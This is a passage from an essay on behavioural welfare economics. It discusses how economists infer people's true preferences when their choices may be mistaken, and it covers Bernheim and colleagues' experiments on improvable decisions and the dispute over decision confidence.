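Economists who want to help people, and not only predict them, have had to make similar assumptions. Besides the gambler who thinks tails is due, Köszegi and Rabin describe two people, Fiona and Giles, who choose between prizes that depend on the next toss of a fair coin. Giles values a prize of x dollars at √x and gives heads and tails equal weight. Fiona does the same if she hasn't seen any tosses, but after six heads she gives tails a weight of 55%. Suppose they choose between these two options:

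| Option | If heads | If tails | Value to Giles | Value to Fiona after six heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $100 | $144 | 11.00 | 11.10 |
| B | $144 | $101 | 11.02 | 10.93 |

Option B is option A with the prizes swapped and an extra dollar added, so Giles takes B, but Fiona takes A. If an economist assumes that she doesn't care how the coin landed but misjudges the odds, he will find that she values money exactly as Giles does. He can then work out that B would serve her better, even though she chose A.

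Nothing Fiona chose could prove that assumption, but it is hard to doubt, because she would presumably accept it herself and her beliefs can be compared with the correct odds. Other cases require a more debatable judgement about when to trust a person. Köszegi and Rabin discuss people who order food in advance and wrongly expect to be as hungry later as they are now. To find out what a meal is worth to a hungry person, they assume that people judge this correctly when they are hungry. But they note that people may judge impulsive consumption more accurately when they don't feel the impulse. So we should trust the hungry woman's judgement about lunch and perhaps distrust the craving man's judgement about wine. Both assumptions are sensible, but an observer couldn't infer either from the two people's choices alone.

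Bernheim and Rangel made an assumption of this second kind in a 2004 model of addiction. In their model, a cue such as the sight of a bottle can put an addict into a state in which he takes the drug regardless of his preferences. An economist should therefore exclude choices made in that state and infer the addict's preferences from the others. For Martin, this means ignoring what he does in front of the wine and counting his request that his wife hide it. Bernheim set out a more general framework for judging people's welfare when they don't always choose well in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016). Economists call the choices that remain after the exclusions the welfare-relevant domain.

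Another approach is to assume something about how reflection changes a person's choices. Ertemel (2026), in *Directional Revision under Two-Horizon Deliberation*, considers people who think harder about one of two kinds of consequence, such as the long-term effects of a choice. He assumes that if this changes their choice between two options, they switch to the one with the better long-term effects. He doesn't assume that the new choice corrects a mistake.

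Suppose Martin ordinarily ranks wine first, a cocktail second and tea last, but tea is the healthiest of the three and the cocktail the least healthy. Thinking about his health can't make him prefer the cocktail to the wine, because wine is healthier and he already prefers it. That leaves three of the six possible rankings, with tea first, second or last. If all three drinks are available, he will choose either wine or tea. The assumption is useful because it rules out the cocktail, but it doesn't settle whether he would give up wine for tea, which is what his friend wanted to know.

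Researchers need further assumptions even to establish that someone's answers conflict. In many experiments, people tend to choose the safer of two lotteries but put a higher price on the riskier one. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) show that stable preferences could produce this pattern if people answer with some random error and differ from one another, although psychologists have often concluded from it that people have no stable preference between the two. Looking only at group percentages, they found that 80% to 90% of several hundred experiments were statistically consistent with stable preferences. When they used choices and prices from the same individuals, and assumed that tastes and errors follow a bell curve, they rejected stability in about 80% of the groups they examined. They note that a rejection might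 mean either that preferences are unstable or that the assumptions about error are wrong.

### Three places where a choice can go wrong

In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) tested three methods for deciding which choices to exclude. They call a choice improvable if someone who had the same information, knew the chooser's objectives completely and reasoned perfectly would choose differently for her. An improvable choice isn't always a mistake, since finding a better option might have taken more effort than it was worth.

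They divide failures of decision-making into three kinds:

- Characterisation fails when the person misunderstands which options she has or what they lead to.
- Judgement fails when she compares the consequences by criteria other than her own objectives.
- Optimisation fails when she doesn't find or choose the option that is best by her criteria.

Suppose a person has objectives u and faces a set of options X, and F describes the consequences of those options. Characterisation fails if she thinks that the options are Z or that G describes the consequences, as with the diner who mistakes wasabi for avocado. Judgement fails if she applies v instead of u. Sam, who keeps drinking although he thinks it best to stop, fits most naturally under failures of optimisation, because he knows which option is best by his own criteria and doesn't take it.

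Bernheim and colleagues doubt that evidence could ever prove a failure of judgement. Their example is the claim that people consume too many sugary drinks because they give too little weight to their health. A researcher might show that drinkers never think about their health although they care about it, underestimate the risk of disease, or don't realise how much a disease would shorten or spoil their lives. But each of these would be a failure to understand the consequences. If someone understands all the consequences and still thinks the drinks are worth it, the researcher has no more facts to offer them.

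Armstrong and Mindermann found much the same gap. A researcher who studies the woman's choices and beliefs can at best discover the criteria she applies. To show that these aren't her real objectives, he would need some other way to learn her real objectives.

After thinking calmly, she might tell him that she gives her health too little weight, but that wouldn't clearly establish a failure of judgement. If she already judges by the stricter criteria and keeps buying the drinks anyway, she resembles Sam, and her failure is one of optimisation. If she judges by the stricter criteria on Sundays and sincerely by the looser ones on Mondays, somebody has to decide which criteria are hers. A defender of the Monday criteria could say that she gives health too much weight on Sundays.

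The doubt shows only that researchers couldn't demonstrate an error of judgement by citing consequences the person already takes into account, so people may still make such errors. Bernheim and colleagues conclude that researchers should look for the other two kinds of failure.

### Three tests that disagree

Bernheim and colleagues ran seven experiments with more than 4,000 people, who made over 74,000 decisions. In a typical task, a person chose between a certain $23 and an 80% chance of $30, which is worth $24 on average. The certain sum was a dollar less than the gamble's average payout in half the tasks and a dollar more in the other half, so anyone who cared only about the average payout would take the certain sum half the time. In the main experiment, with 999 people, those who described the options before choosing took the certain sum 74% of the time.

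The researchers also offered versions in which both chances were a fifth as large, such as a choice between a 20% chance of $23 and a 16% chance of $30. People chose the safer option 15 percentage points less often in these versions. Expected utility theory rules out this difference, known as the common ratio effect, for the same reason it rules out Allais's choices.

Economists have long argued about whether such caution over small sums is a preference or an error. The three methods gave three different answers:

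| Method | Evidence that a choice is improvable | What happened | What the method implies about caution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Characterisation assessment | The person describes the options wrongly | People took the certain sum 75% of the time after a correct description and 67% after an incorrect one | Misunderstanding doesn't explain it |
| Decision confidence | The person reports low confidence in the choice | People took the safer option in 78% of confident choices and 43% of unconfident ones | The *lack* of caution is the error |
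| Pattern matching | The same pattern appears in similar tasks that have a right answer | People took the certain sum 76% of the time in gambles, and its counterpart 64% of the time in tasks without risk | Caution is an error |

The tasks without risk looked like the gambles, but every ticket in a bag paid the same amount. One option might be $23 and the other 0.8 × $30, which is $24, so the researchers knew which choice was right and could also use these tasks to check the first method. People who described both options correctly took the larger sum 97% of the time, compared with 65% for the others. But people who described both options correctly still made about a quarter of all the wrong choices. In those cases they tended to avoid whichever option they had to calculate, perhaps because they didn't trust their arithmetic. A misunderstanding found by this method is therefore good evidence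 that a choice could be improved, but the method misses many such choices.

The other two methods should catch more, since neither requires the researcher to guess in advance what people might misunderstand. To find out why these two methods contradicted each other, Bernheim and colleagues first asked 600 new participants why they had felt less than fully confident. The participants rated eight possible reasons, each illustrated with a story about choosing between two social events. For half of the gambles that participants were asked to explain, the top reason was that they couldn't know what their chosen option would pay. Reasons that suggested a badly made decision, such as not understanding the options or relying on a doubtful shortcut, came top for only 22%, compared with 52% in the tasks without risk.

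Someone may have excellent reasons to take a gamble and still feel unsure because she might lose. If economists exclude choices like hers because the person felt unsure, they will remove good decisions to take risks and keep the cautious ones, which makes caution look more correct than it is.

Pattern matching had a different problem, because many people seem to have mistaken the riskless tasks for gambles. When participants described the options before choosing, they called at least one riskless option risky in 12% of these tasks. In those cases they took the apparently safe option 71% of the time, compared with 53% when they recognised that there was no risk. Another experiment presented all the real gambles first, then the riskless tasks with a reminder in a red box that they involved no risk. People took the counterpart of the certain sum only 56% of the time, while their rate of cautious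 choices in real gambles stayed at 77%.

So most of the resemblance probably came from people applying their ordinary dislike of risk where there was none. That is certainly a mistake, but it doesn't show that they are wrong to dislike real risk. The proposal in *Supervised Reward Inference* could go wrong in a similar way. Someone might take wrong turns in a maze with a known exit because she misread the researcher's instructions, and those mistakes would then be a poor guide to what she does when she is alone.

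### What do people mean when they say they are unsure?

Enke and Graeber (2026), in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*, object to the conclusions about confidence. They have used people's uncertainty about their own decisions in earlier research, but say they never meant it as a general way to detect mistakes. They also point out that economists still disagree about whether caution over small sums is an error, so nobody can test a measure of error by checking whether it correlates with such caution.

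Enke and Graeber then repeated the survey about reasons with 206 people. As before, participants said in about half of the cases that they were unsure mainly because they couldn't know what they would get. This time, the researchers also asked these participants what they meant. In 74% of these cases, participants answered that not knowing the payout made them uncertain *which option they preferred*, not merely how much money they would receive.

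This answer fits evidence that gambles with more variable payouts are harder to evaluate. In a large set of earlier data, people who faced the same choice between a gamble and a certain sum five times in a row were more likely to contradict themselves when the gamble's payout was more variable. But the added question offered only two answers, and one sounds more thoughtful, so the 74% may be somewhat too high.

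Neither team thinks that low confidence reliably identifies a bad decision. Enke and Graeber add that a person may not know exactly how much she dislikes risk, and may choose as sensibly as anyone could given that uncertainty. Her choice might then fail to match her true preferences, even though a perfect adviser with the same information would choose the same way. This possibility makes it harder for an observer to infer her preferences from her choices.

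### What evidence other than choices could add

Köszegi and Rabin note that economists can observe many things besides choices, including what people say, whether they smile, and what happens in their brains. Some of this evidence can distinguish between explanations that fit the same choices. When participants took $23 over 0.8 × $30 ($24), their choices alone didn't show whether they had miscalculated or thought they were gambling, but their descriptions of the options often did.

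Reports also need interpretation, as the dispute about confidence shows. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to them too if we count speech as behaviour. Martin may tell his wife that he wants to stop because it is true, or because saying so ends the conversation. To use his remark as evidence, we have to assume that he is sincere and knows his own motives. The shoppers who explained their choice of stockings were sincere but wrong about theirs. Still, most people would accept this assumption more readily if Martin said the same thing to a stranger, when he had nothing to gain.

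How long people take can be evidence of how they decide. In Bernheim and colleagues' main experiment, participants spent an average of 65 seconds on incorrect descriptions of gambles and 45 seconds on correct ones, so carelessness and haste probably don't explain most of the errors. But a long pause can have several causes. Martin might hesitate before opening a bottle because he is struggling not to drink, or because he is choosing between two bottles he likes equally.

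Evidence about the mechanism inside a person is more powerful, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns an observer who knows only the policy. Choices alone can't distinguish a person from a machine that looks up her choices in a table, but an engineer who opened the machine could tell the difference. If scientists found that Martin's brain represents what would happen if he stopped drinking, and that he uses this representation to plan his mornings, the indifferent planner would be a very poor description of him. If they also found that the sight of wine triggers a habit that bypasses these plans, they would have good reason to think he is weak-willed rather than muddled every morning.

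Observers with a complete diagram of the mechanism behind Martin's drinking would still have to decide which parts of it are his goals, as functionalists must with the unwilling addict. The diagram would show how his craving overrides his plan to stop each evening, but not that the plan is what he really wants. Someone who thinks people are most themselves when they are carried away could use the same diagram to argue that he really wants the wine.

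In some people, such as the retirement saver, even a perfect scan might find no settled preference.
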